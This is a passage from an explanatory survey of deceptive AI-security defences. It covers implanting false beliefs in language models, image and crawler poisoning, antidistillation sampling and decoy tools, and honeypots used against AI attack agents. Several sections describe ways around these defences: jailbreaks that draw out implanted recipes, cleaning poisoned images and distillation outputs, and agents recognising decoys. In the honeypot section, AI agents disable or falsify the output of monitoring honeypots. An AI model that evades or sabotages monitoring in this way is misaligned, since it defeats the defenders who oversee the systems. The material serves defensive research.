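Another approach is to try to change what the model treats as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) first describe in detail a world where a false claim is true. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises many examples of each. The researchers train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, the same way it originally learned from web pages.

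The researchers used this method to teach models false information about making ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and about breaking into a maximum-security biological laboratory. The models still refused direct requests. Given a jailbreak containing 400 examples, they almost always gave the false version. One recipe for a Molotov cocktail called for orange juice, baking soda and mint.

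The training also weakened the models' refusals slightly. An automated attack that failed on the original Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on the altered models, although it produced only false information about the four subjects. A general safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The weaker refusals could therefore help an attacker with any dangerous subject that the false documents did not cover.

### Being wrong and lying

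A model that gives an attacker a honeypot, or a system that makes up a misleading answer when it detects an attack, can still contain the correct information. If a developer instead deceives the model by successfully implanting a false belief, the model is mistaken rather than lying, and a jailbreak that makes it answer frankly only brings out the error.

Real models fall between these cases. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes them as having belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such tendencies go by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods: training on synthetic documents, giving instructions in the prompt, and editing the weights directly.

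Direct edits often failed to change the model's answers to related questions. Prompts worked until someone challenged the model. Beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived a four-turn debate with another model, and also held when the researchers told the model its training had included something false. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept facts supplied in its prompt. The resulting beliefs resisted push-back better than those from ordinary prompting, but less well than those from training on documents about the particular fact.

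Training instilled obvious falsehoods much less firmly. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. An attacker could do the same by asking a model to find the errors in instructions it has written.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model's internal activity shows which implanted facts are false. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B, trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and tested it on facts left out of the classifier's training. It recognised most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from before. False chemistry contradicts what a model has already learned, so it probably resembles the facts that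 the classifier caught. But the classifier may have detected the style of the synthetic documents, which contain unusually many words expressing surprise, so its success does not prove that the model disbelieved the false facts.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on false facts also leaves traces in its activations that can reveal what those facts are about. Using fewer training documents or adding unrelated ones made the traces fainter, but it affected how strongly the model held the false belief. Finding the traces requires comparing the model with the version from before this training, so a developer could make them harder to find by never publishing that version.

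### False documents compared with filtering

A developer can also leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which amounted to about 8 percent of the main training documents.

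A multiple-choice test measured related knowledge, leaving out questions that models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered models scored about 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the test did not show the options together, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their general abilities did not clearly decline.

O'Brien and colleagues expected false information to improve on this. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other made radical changes and constantly referred to school-level cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten documents into the last phase of training.

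Adding the false documents worked no better than filtering alone. It slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but did not help against the other attacks and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text about biology, even when false, helped the models guess well, and that rewriting each document separately failed to produce a coherent set of false beliefs. Wang, Griffin and colleagues avoided that problem by writing thousands of documents around one consistent story for each subject.

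The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Wang, Griffin and colleagues tried to replace what a model already knew about four narrow subjects, and checked whether it repeated their false version. O'Brien and colleagues tried to cover a whole field, and checked whether the model could choose the correct answer. The same model could write a false recipe and still recognise a true statement in a list.

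O'Brien and colleagues also tried something closer to honeypot training. They trained two small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on answers that complied incompetently with harmful requests. This did not protect the models against jailbreaks, whereas circuit breaking did. Unlike Simko and colleagues, they did not train the models to prefer these answers over working ones. Their judge also gave credit for attempted compliance, which counts against a model meant to comply badly.

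Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to start again. Anthropic notes that removing harmful knowledge afterwards is difficult, and false documents are attractive partly because a developer can train an existing model on them. But filtering is improving. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens rather than whole documents works at scale, even when the labels marking dangerous text are imperfect.

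### Fine-tuning and correct information in the prompt

An attacker with the weights can try to train the model on correct information. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than earlier safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms. They think good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the test and document collection they used cost over $200,000 to make.

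No comparable result exists for false beliefs about dangerous subjects. The nearest evidence is the slight slowing in *Deep Ignorance*, but the models in that test were also trained on filtered data. Wang, Griffin and colleagues do not report whether their false recipes would survive fine-tuning, and they warn that similar methods often leave the original knowledge in the weights.

Giving the model correct information is easier still. Filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together. False beliefs may be somewhat harder to correct, because the model has a competing answer. Yet Wang, Griffin and colleagues found that their models became better at choosing the truth when the prompt described both the true and the false version of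 a fact and asked which was right, especially when the falsehood was implausible. They leave open whether a model that can search the web would correct its false recipes. An attacker who already has the correct instructions gains little from having the model confirm them, but one who has only fragments could use them to expose the model's errors.

### Spread to harmless questions

The main objection to implanting false beliefs is that they may affect the answers people get to other questions. The method works partly because models apply implanted beliefs to related topics. After Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it used the higher temperature when estimating bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. False information about a poison might similarly affect answers about safe storage or medical treatment.

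Evidence on whether the effects of such training spread unintentionally to other subjects is limited and mixed. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found that a 3-billion-parameter model changed its assessments of unrelated statements. An 8-billion-parameter model kept those assessments mostly stable but did not always update closely related beliefs. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on political conversations and found that the training had less effect on more distant subjects but still influenced a separate task involving gender bias.

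In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model trained on false documents tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. Developers can reduce this, as the researchers did, by mixing the false documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and putting a marker at the start of each false one.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues found that model scores in college chemistry did not fall after they implanted false information about ricin and methamphetamine. This suggests that chemistry knowledge in general was not damaged, but *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) notes that broad tests can miss errors confined to one subject. A better test would cover the nearest harmless subjects, such as how doctors recognise ricin poisoning or how to clean a house where someone has made methamphetamine.

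Filtering can harm the same users by removing legitimate biology from the training data, and the model may still answer questions without the information it needs. But a developer can give a filtered model the missing documents when a trusted user needs them, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. If the model was instead trained to believe a falsehood, the correct document would have to override what the model learned from thousands of false ones.

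## Poisoned data against scraping, copying and face recognition

A developer that trains its own model on false documents controls the whole process. When someone else trains a model on a photograph, a website's pages or a hosted model's answers, the owner doesn't control the training but can alter the data beforehand. Poisoned data is data altered to make a model that trains on it or reads it malfunction.

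### Small changes to pictures

An image model converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. Pictures that look alike to people usually have similar features, but software such as Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade can search for slight pixel edits that change the features a lot.

People can use Fawkes to alter photographs of themselves before posting them. A company building a face-recognition system collects named photographs from the web, and the system learns which features go with each name. From the altered photographs, it learns the wrong features for that person, so it fails to match an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera. When Fawkes appeared in 2020, its developers reported that it prevented recognition more than 95 percent of the time.

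Glaze is for artists. Anyone can imitate an artist by fine-tuning an image generator on some of the artist's works. For each picture x, Glaze looks for the change δ that minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x))‖² + α · max(0, V(δ) − p)

Here Φ gives a picture's features, and Ω(x) is a copy of the picture that another program has repainted in a different style. The first term is small when the altered picture and the repainted copy have nearly the same features. V(δ) estimates how visible the change is to people, and the second term adds a penalty, weighted by α, once visibility exceeds a limit p. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) explains that the visibility measure is meant to keep the change imperceptible. A generator that trains on the altered pictures learns the other style.

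*Glaze* (2023) reported that the method disrupted more than 92 percent of ordinary attempts at imitation and more than 85 percent of attempts designed to get around it. It also acknowledged that an imitator could use works the artist had published before Glaze existed, and that future techniques might defeat the protection.

Nightshade targets companies that train image generators on pictures from across the web. A poisoned picture might look like a dog to a person and be captioned "dog", but the generator detects the features of a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. *Nightshade* (2023) reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator, responds to a chosen prompt. So few are enough because even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one subject.

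Owners poison their pictures to deter companies from scraping them after being asked not to. A film studio, for example, could poison its pictures of Cinderella. A company that scraped them could try to filter out the poisoned ones, but it would have to check millions or billions of pictures. Even if the filter worked perfectly, the owner would get part of what they wanted, because the company would no longer train on their work.

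### Cleaning the pictures

Other researchers soon found ways to remove the changes. IMPRESS generates a new picture that looks like the protected one, and DiffPure uses an image generator to clean the picture. *GLEAN* (2024) is designed to isolate the added pattern and remove it directly. The Glaze team responded to some of these attacks with version 2.1, which it said was more resistant to methods that add noise or discard detail.

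*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. It found that simple, widely available techniques, such as enlarging a picture with upscaling software, could get past all three. The Glaze team had declined to share code that would let the researchers adjust Glaze's settings, so the researchers used the public program at its strongest setting. They judged Glaze's changes to be no more visible than those of the other tools, so more visible changes might have protected pictures better, but would also have spoiled them.

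LightShed (2025) detects and removes the changes. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the program converts a picture into a form that suppresses its subject and amplifies any added pattern. From this it estimates the pattern, subtracts the estimate from the picture, and scores how likely the picture is to have been protected. The study applied it to pictures protected with Glaze, Nightshade or both.

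Removing Nightshade from a picture is worse for artists than detecting it, because a company can then train on the cleaned picture. If the company can only detect Nightshade, its safest choice is to discard the picture, which is what the artist wanted.

### The argument from waiting

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) make a more general objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A person alters a photograph once, before posting it. A company that scrapes the photograph can keep it indefinitely and train a new model on it whenever face recognition improves. The alteration therefore protects the person only if it fools every future model.

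Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes, which people had downloaded more than 500,000 times, and a similar tool called LowKey. They found that later advances in computer vision could undo the protection on pictures a company had already collected, even if the company didn't know they were poisoned. A company that does know about the tool can act sooner by running it on its own pictures and training a model to recognise people despite the changes.

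Unlike most computer security updates, a better version of this protection helps only with new photographs, because the old ones are already in someone else's collection. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance each year of finding a way past a particular version. The chance that a photograph is still protected after ten years is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. When a version is broken, everyone who used it loses protection at the same time.

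The argument applies most strongly to faces, since a person may want to stay unrecognised for decades. Poison that lasts two years is more useful to someone who mainly wants to delay a company or make its next model more expensive to train. But a temporary defence can do harm if people trust it too much, because someone who believes that Fawkes protects them may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

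### Mazes for web crawlers

AI companies gather training data with crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages. Websites can publish a request not to be crawled, but crawlers can ignore it. Some site owners therefore use tarpits, mazes of generated pages that link to more generated pages. According to heise online's *AI labyrinth to ward off unwanted bots*, a developer presented a tarpit called Nepenthes in January 2025.

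Two months later Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, launched a similar service for all its customers. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) reports that AI crawlers were sending more than 50 billion requests a day across its network, just under 1 percent of all requests. Cloudflare had found that blocking a crawler could alert its operator, who then changed tactics. A maze doesn't alert the operator in this way, much as a misleading answer gives an attack program less to learn from than a refusal does.

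When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised crawler, it adds links to the page that people can't see. The links lead into a maze of pages that an open-source language model has written in advance, so the maze does not slow the real site down. The generated pages include instructions for search engines not to list them. Cloudflare reasons that no person would follow four links into irrelevant text, so it also uses the maze to identify crawlers. It adds the visitors it catches to a list of known bots and uses the data to improve its detection software.

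AI Labyrinth's pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site being scraped, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. A model trained on them would learn little about the site but probably nothing false, so the pages aren't poison in the same sense as Nightshade.

Little is known about how well the maze works. Cloudflare's announcement gives no figures on how long crawlers stayed in it, how much it cost their operators or how much it degraded any model. An operator could limit the damage by collecting fewer pages from each site or discarding pages unrelated to the site's subject. Cloudflare acknowledges that bots already look for hidden links, and it planned to replace simple ones with more realistic networks of pages.

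### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks on Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000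 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

A single request often looked ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which is suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Reasoning was a particular target because a student model learns more from a written account of how to solve a problem than from the solution alone. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

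The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. OpenAI and Google have also reported such attacks, and Lawfare mentions one of 100,000 queries on Gemini. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and used the first disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But three US security agencies reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, describing distillation as central to the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

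Distillation matters for safety as well as business, because a student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic also found that distillation could give a student dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

### From altered probabilities to altered reasoning

Defenders were poisoning the outputs of smaller models before chatbots became common. In 2020, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed prediction poisoning to protect image classifiers, which give each possible label a probability. A thief can send a classifier many pictures and train a copy on the probabilities it returns. The defence alters those probabilities to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. An honest customer who only wants the most likely label may notice little change.

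A language model's answer is a long text, which makes it harder to corrupt without anyone noticing. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. The developer can't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a small proxy model in its place. The developer works out which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on a chosen test, such as a set of maths problems. It then saves a second copy of the proxy with the weights moved a small step, of size ε, in that direction.

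For each possible next token k, let P(k) be its probability in the original proxy and P′(k) its probability in the damaged copy. The token's poison score is

Δ(k) = [log P′(k) − log P(k)] ÷ ε

If T(k) is the teacher's own probability for the token, the defended teacher chooses it with a probability proportional to

exp[log T(k) ÷ τ + λΔ(k)]

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the poison. With λ = 0, the teacher behaves normally.

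Training a student on a token changes the student's weights to make that token more probable. A token that is more probable in the damaged proxy than in the original is therefore one that tends to move a student towards the damage. More exactly, if ℓ is the proxy's error on the test, a small training step of size η on token k changes the error by about

η⟨∇ℓ, ∇log P(k)⟩

where ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change, and the angle brackets measure how closely the two directions agree. The same product also gives the rate at which log P(k) rises as the weights move in the direction ∇ℓ, which is what Δ(k) estimates. This saves a great deal of work. The developer can score the whole vocabulary by running the two proxies once each, without simulating a training step for every token.

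Suppose the teacher gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, at τ = 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for "add" and +0.5 for "multiply", the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. A token with a near-zero probability under the teacher usually stays rare, which is meant to keep the text sensible.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, as a real attacker's might. They compared the method with simply making the teacher's output more random. Both methods could make the student perform worse than it would have with no distillation, but added randomness had to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent to do so, while antidistillation sampling could keep it at 70 percent.

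### The cost to honest users

The developer usually can't tell an honest customer from a distiller, so both receive the poisoned text. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) summarise the original results as a fall of about 20 percent in the teacher's accuracy and about 40 percent in the student's. Few paying customers would accept such a large loss of accuracy in the teacher.

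Accuracy also understates the damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that the poisoned reasoning was often ungrammatical, contained nonsensical tokens and got stuck in loops. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning that switched to another language even though the question was in English. The final answer may still be correct in such cases, so an accuracy test shows no loss, but the reasoning is much less useful to someone who reads it to check the answer or learn how to solve the problem.

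The method also slows the teacher, because the proxies have to run for every token. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured an overhead of 2.9 times the teacher's own time for the leading defence on a set of school maths problems. A simpler method it proposes had an overhead of about 1.6 times.

Other defences try to avoid making outputs worse for the user. DOGe trains the teacher to give outputs that are harder to learn from, though *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that its outputs changed topic abruptly or repeated points in different words. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the teacher's reasoning after it is produced, so the teacher's ability to find correct answers does not change. *Hiding in Plain Sight* concentrates its changes on the few sentences that most affect the rest of the reasoning, to make the poison harder to spot.

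### Cleaning and retraining

Early tests assumed that the attacker would ask each question once and train on the unedited answers. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a slightly more careful attacker, using 5,231 maths problems and the same models as the original study. Deleting repeated passages was enough to make the poisoned reasoning useful again. At every strength of the defence that left the teacher at least 70 percent accurate, the student did better than it would have without distillation.

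The attacker could also ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three weakest of five settings, making twice as many queries as there were problems almost restored the student's normal accuracy. The attacker needed more queries at the stronger settings, but so did honest users trying to get a correct answer. When Libon and colleagues allowed the attacker only as many queries as an honest user would need, the student still recovered almost fully at those settings. A query limit that stopped the attacker would therefore also stop many honest users.

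Some developers let users supply the start of a model's answer. Supplying just the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 percentage points. Anthropic has removed this option from its recent models.

*The Distillation Game* similarly found that students who adapted to the defence scored roughly 50 percent higher than the usual tests suggested. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that an attacker can also use outside software to check answers and throw away the wrong ones. Rewording the text is less reliable. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that a defence that corrupts the style of the reasoning still worked after the text was rewritten by DIPPER, a program that replaces words and reorders sentences across whole paragraphs. However, DIPPER is built on a language model from 2020, and current models can rewrite text much more thoroughly.

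Real attackers are also unlikely to stop after distillation. They can continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and training makes its correct answers more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the poison's effect would last through this training in two students, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The figures are average accuracy on three sets of maths problems.

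| Reasoning used for distillation | Qwen before reinforcement learning | Qwen after | Llama before reinforcement learning | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unpoisoned | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Lightly poisoned (teacher loses 10% of its accuracy) | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mildly poisoned (teacher loses 30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
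| Heavily poisoned (teacher loses 86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

On Qwen, the damage from light and mild poison disappeared, which is the basis for the paper's title. But after reinforcement learning, even distillation on clean reasoning had improved Qwen by only 0.3 points over no distillation. The poison had almost no gain to prevent, so this result is weak evidence about whether the poison failed.

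The Llama result is more informative, because clean reasoning still gave an advantage of 3.6 points. Light poison turned that into a loss of 2 points, so the attacker would have done better without the stolen data. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. The method would then be simpler than it seems, but still as effective against this attacker. Their stronger objection is that the Llama student was not noticeably hurt straight after distillation unless the teacher lost at least 10 percent of its accuracy. They doubt that any company would accept even that loss.

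Companies currently rely more on withholding a model's reasoning than on poisoning it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Javaheri and colleagues found that the summaries still reveal enough to train a student model almost as well as the full reasoning does. They recommend looking for patterns across many related requests, although these are harder to find when attackers use thousands of accounts.

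### Decoy tools in Claude Code

Anthropic has built a deceptive defence of this kind into Claude Code, whose source code it accidentally published in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to the programmer alex000kim (2026), one setting makes Claude Code ask Anthropic's server to add fake tools to the list of real ones in the model's instructions. Anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would collect the fake tools too, and that model might learn to call tools that don't exist.

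The setting applied only to people using Anthropic's own command-line program, and Anthropic could switch it on or off remotely. The code shows that the feature existed, but not how many sessions it affected or whether it ever made a copied model worse. Libon and colleagues cite it as evidence that such defences have moved from research into products. One advantage of fake tools over antidistillation sampling is that they need not change the model's answers. But a distiller who knows about them can delete them from the recordings with a simple search, and the leak made them public.

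### Who can filter the poison

In each setting, the person training the unwanted model can try to filter out the poison. How hard this is depends on how much data they need to clean, whether they can recognise a clean result, and whether the data will still be valuable if they have to wait.

| Poisoned data | How the trainer can get past it | Cost to the trainer | What the owner can still change |
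|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | Wait for a better model, or train one to ignore the changes | Mostly delay | Only new photographs |
| Art | Upscale the pictures or run a removal program | Small for one artist's work, larger for billions of pictures | Only new pictures |
| Generated web pages | Collect fewer pages per site, or discard irrelevant ones | Some lost pages | The whole maze, at any time |
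| A model's reasoning | Delete repetitions, check answers and ask again | More queries and computing | All future answers |

Someone imitating a single artist may need to clean only a few dozen pictures, so even a slow removal program is good enough. A company collecting billions of pictures has to pay to check each one. This favours Nightshade over Glaze, as long as removal programs remain expensive to run on that scale.

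Waiting is also less attractive to a distiller than to a face-recognition company. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during MiniMax's campaign, which suggests that answers from an older model lose value quickly. The developer can also change its poison for every new answer, whereas a photograph keeps the protection it had when its owner posted it.

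But distillers rarely have to wait, because most tests of these defences use maths problems, where software can check the answers. Poison should be harder to filter out of legal advice or an essay, which have no single correct answer, but honest users would have just as much trouble noticing it. A developer could protect most users by poisoning only the answers it gives to accounts it suspects, much as Cloudflare shows its maze only to suspected crawlers, but the defence would then depend on identifying the right accounts.

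## What happens when the attacker expects deception

Most of the attacking agents in the tests described so far had no warning that their targets might contain decoys. A real attacker can read the published research and add a warning to the agent's instructions. A vague warning can help the defender by making the agent hesitate over real assets as well as fake ones, but a list of signs to look for can help the agent avoid the decoys.

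### Warning human attackers

The main evidence about human attackers comes from the Tularosa study, an experiment with 130 professional red-teamers, who test organisations' security by attacking their systems with permission. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), the red-teamers spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network. The researchers varied two factors independently, creating four groups.

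| | Not told about deception | Told that there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| Network without decoys | Control group | Warning alone |
| Network with decoys | Decoys alone | Decoys and warning |

Both the decoys and the warning hindered progress towards the real targets. According to *Rouxii*, participants who had heard that deception was possible made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. Those who believed there was deception were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. Cox (2025), in *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, quotes a participant who had faced no decoys but blamed "successful deception put into place in the network" for the lack of an exploit that day.

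The group that received only the warning shows that believing in decoys can hinder an attacker even when there are none. But that warning came from the people running the exercise, whom participants could generally trust. An intruder who reads the same claim on a victim's network has good reason to suspect a bluff.

### Warning AI agents

Tracebit repeated the experiment with ten AI models in a test account on Amazon Web Services, and its *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports 951 attack runs. According to *Webinar*, Brucato's (2026) introduction to the study, in 95.9 percent of the runs that ended in a compromise, canaries raised an alarm before the attack succeeded, with a median warning of 8 minutes.

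Telling an agent that deception might be present cut full compromises from 20 to 3 percent, with no other change to the environment, according to Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026). Tracebit's later work defines full compromise as gaining both administrator access and a lasting foothold. A warned agent that fell short of this could still have stolen data.

At those rates, if every run were independent, an attacker would need 23 attempts to have a better than even chance of at least one full compromise, compared with 4 without the warning. This would be a serious obstacle for someone who has to avoid notice, but a small one for someone who can run dozens of agents at once and does not mind setting off alarms.

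The figures are also averages over ten models of very different ability. The five strongest achieved full compromise in 36 percent of unwarned runs in Tracebit's July study. The models in its October study reached some objective in nearly every run without special traps. hrbrmstr mentions a large fall for Claude Opus 4.7, so the effect was not limited to weak models, but newer models may respond differently.

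A warning about decoys may affect a model differently from a person. A red-teamer who hears it may start to doubt their own judgement. A model receives it as part of the operator's instructions and may simply treat it as an order to be careful. In a 2025 demonstration, Cox asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help attacking several cloud resources, and a short reminder in the prompt that one might be a honeypot reversed the model's assessment. This was a single exchange with one model.

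If one sentence can make an agent much more cautious, then its tendency to try everything within reach is partly a default that an operator can change. This complicates the usual explanation of why canaries catch agents. Tracebit argues that an agent tries everything because it loses almost nothing by trying.

### The apparent conflict with Honeyquest

The models in *Hacking the Hackers* usually attacked traps even when they recognised them, which suggests that a warning might be useless. hrbrmstr reports that the researchers noticed the conflict with Tracebit's result and called for further work on whether the environment, the prompts or the kinds of decoy explain the difference.

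The prompts are probably part of the answer. Honeyquest asks for lines that look like traps as well as lines worth attacking, so every model in that test was warned that traps were possible. The test had no unwarned group, so it could not measure the effect of a warning. It showed instead that models that mentioned traps more often did not avoid them more often.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Honeyquest counted the lines that a model marked for attack, while Tracebit counted completed compromises. A warned agent might touch as many canaries as before but spend so long checking what it finds that it never gains full control. Both results would then be correct, and the defender would get as many alarms and suffer fewer compromises. If the warned agent instead avoids the canaries and gives up on risky attacks, the defender suffers fewer compromises but also receives fewer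 alarms. An experiment that warned half of its live agents and counted both alarms and compromises could show which of these happens.

### Telling an agent what to look for

In *Rouxii*, a study from the Technical University of Denmark, a language model chose which probes to run against a target machine, and ordinary software carried them out. The model then classified each service as real, a honeypot or absent. The study compared two versions of this agent with the same models, probes and targets. One saw only its probe results. The other also received much more than a warning: an explanation of which results are known signs of a honeypot, and a rule for classifying them.

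The target machine was set up in eleven ways. A remote login service was real, fake or missing, and two honeypots that imitate industrial equipment were each present or missing. Three open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ran twelve times on every setup. These runs, plus tests of two existing attack programs, produced 1,544 reports.

| Outcome | Probe results only | Probe results with known signs explained |
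|---|---|---|
| Honeypot services correctly identified | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Fake login service alone | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Fake industrial services alone | 91 of 864 (11%) | 838 of 864 (97%) |
| Real login service mistaken for a honeypot | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The signs appeared in the probe results almost equally often for both versions, so the agent without the explanation usually had the evidence but did not use it. The researchers conclude that detection is limited by framing rather than by a lack of evidence. But the longer prompt also supplied knowledge of particular honeypots, and the paper itself describes a knowledge gap in the models. The result shows that an agent can apply a published catalogue of signs almost perfectly, but not how well a suspicious agent would recognise a decoy that the catalogue does not cover.

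The 97 percent figure also depends heavily on the industrial services, and the test included no real industrial equipment. A model that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored perfectly on them. The login service is a fairer test because it was sometimes real, and the figure there rose from 68 to 98 percent. The low false-alarm rate comes from the login service alone, and with only 142 classifications the true rate could be as high as about 4 percent.

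The two existing attack programs had no special knowledge of honeypots and did poorly. One, PentestGPT, recognised 11 percent of the honeypots and never properly engaged with 62 percent, often because its tools could not get a response. The slowest combination took about two and a half hours per round, while the unwarned Rouxii agent averaged about five minutes. Honeypots that predate AI attackers can therefore still waste an unprepared agent's time.

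At the end of each run, the researchers asked the model for its next action twice, first without and then with a reminder that honeypots were present. The reminder changed 183 of 795 planned attacks (23 percent) into decisions to avoid the target when the model had not been told the signs of a honeypot, and 234 of 584 (40 percent) when it had. These counts include both honeypots and real services, so some of the avoided targets may have been real.

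Even with the reminder, the version without the explained signs recommended attacking 27 percent of the services it had identified as honeypots, and the better-informed version 21 percent. These attacks could be deliberate rather than failures to avoid a recognised trap, because the researchers had given the agent ways to sabotage honeypots. They found that it could disable one kind and make another report false data. The better-informed version chose sabotage in 99 percent of its opportunities. The researchers reported the flaws to the honeypots' maintainers before publication, and one project has since fixed its software.

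Sabotage matters because defenders often assume that if a honeypot raises no alerts, nobody has broken in. If an attacker can disable the honeypot without triggering its monitoring, that assumption fails. Defenders can reduce the risk by regularly testing honeypots from outside and comparing their reports with other records.

### Five real assets and twenty decoys

A simple calculation shows how much recognition changes an attack. Suppose a network contains 5 real assets and 20 decoys. The agent inspects all 25, skips those it takes for decoys and picks its first target at random from the rest. If it recognises a fraction r of the decoys and never mistakes a real asset for one, the chance that its first target is a decoy is about

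20(1 − r) ÷ [20(1 − r) + 5]

At Rouxii's lower recognition rate of 19 percent, an average of 16.2 decoys remain, and the chance is 16.2 ÷ 21.2, or about 76 percent. At 97 percent, an average of 0.6 decoys remain, and the chance is 0.6 ÷ 5.6, or about 11 percent. (The formula uses the average number of remaining decoys. Allowing for chance variation lowers the last figure to about 9 percent.)

| Decoys recognised | Average number left | Chance that the first target is a decoy | Chance that at least one decoy escapes recognition |
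|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 80% | 100% |
| 19% | 16.2 | 76% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 10 | 67% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 2 | 29% | 88% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 11% | 46% |

Moderate skill at recognising decoys barely helps the attacker in this example. An agent that spots half of them still picks a decoy first two times in three. The defence weakens sharply only when recognition is nearly perfect. Against an agent that recognises 97 percent of decoys, the defender would need 540 of them instead of 20 to restore the 76 percent chance that the agent picks a decoy first.

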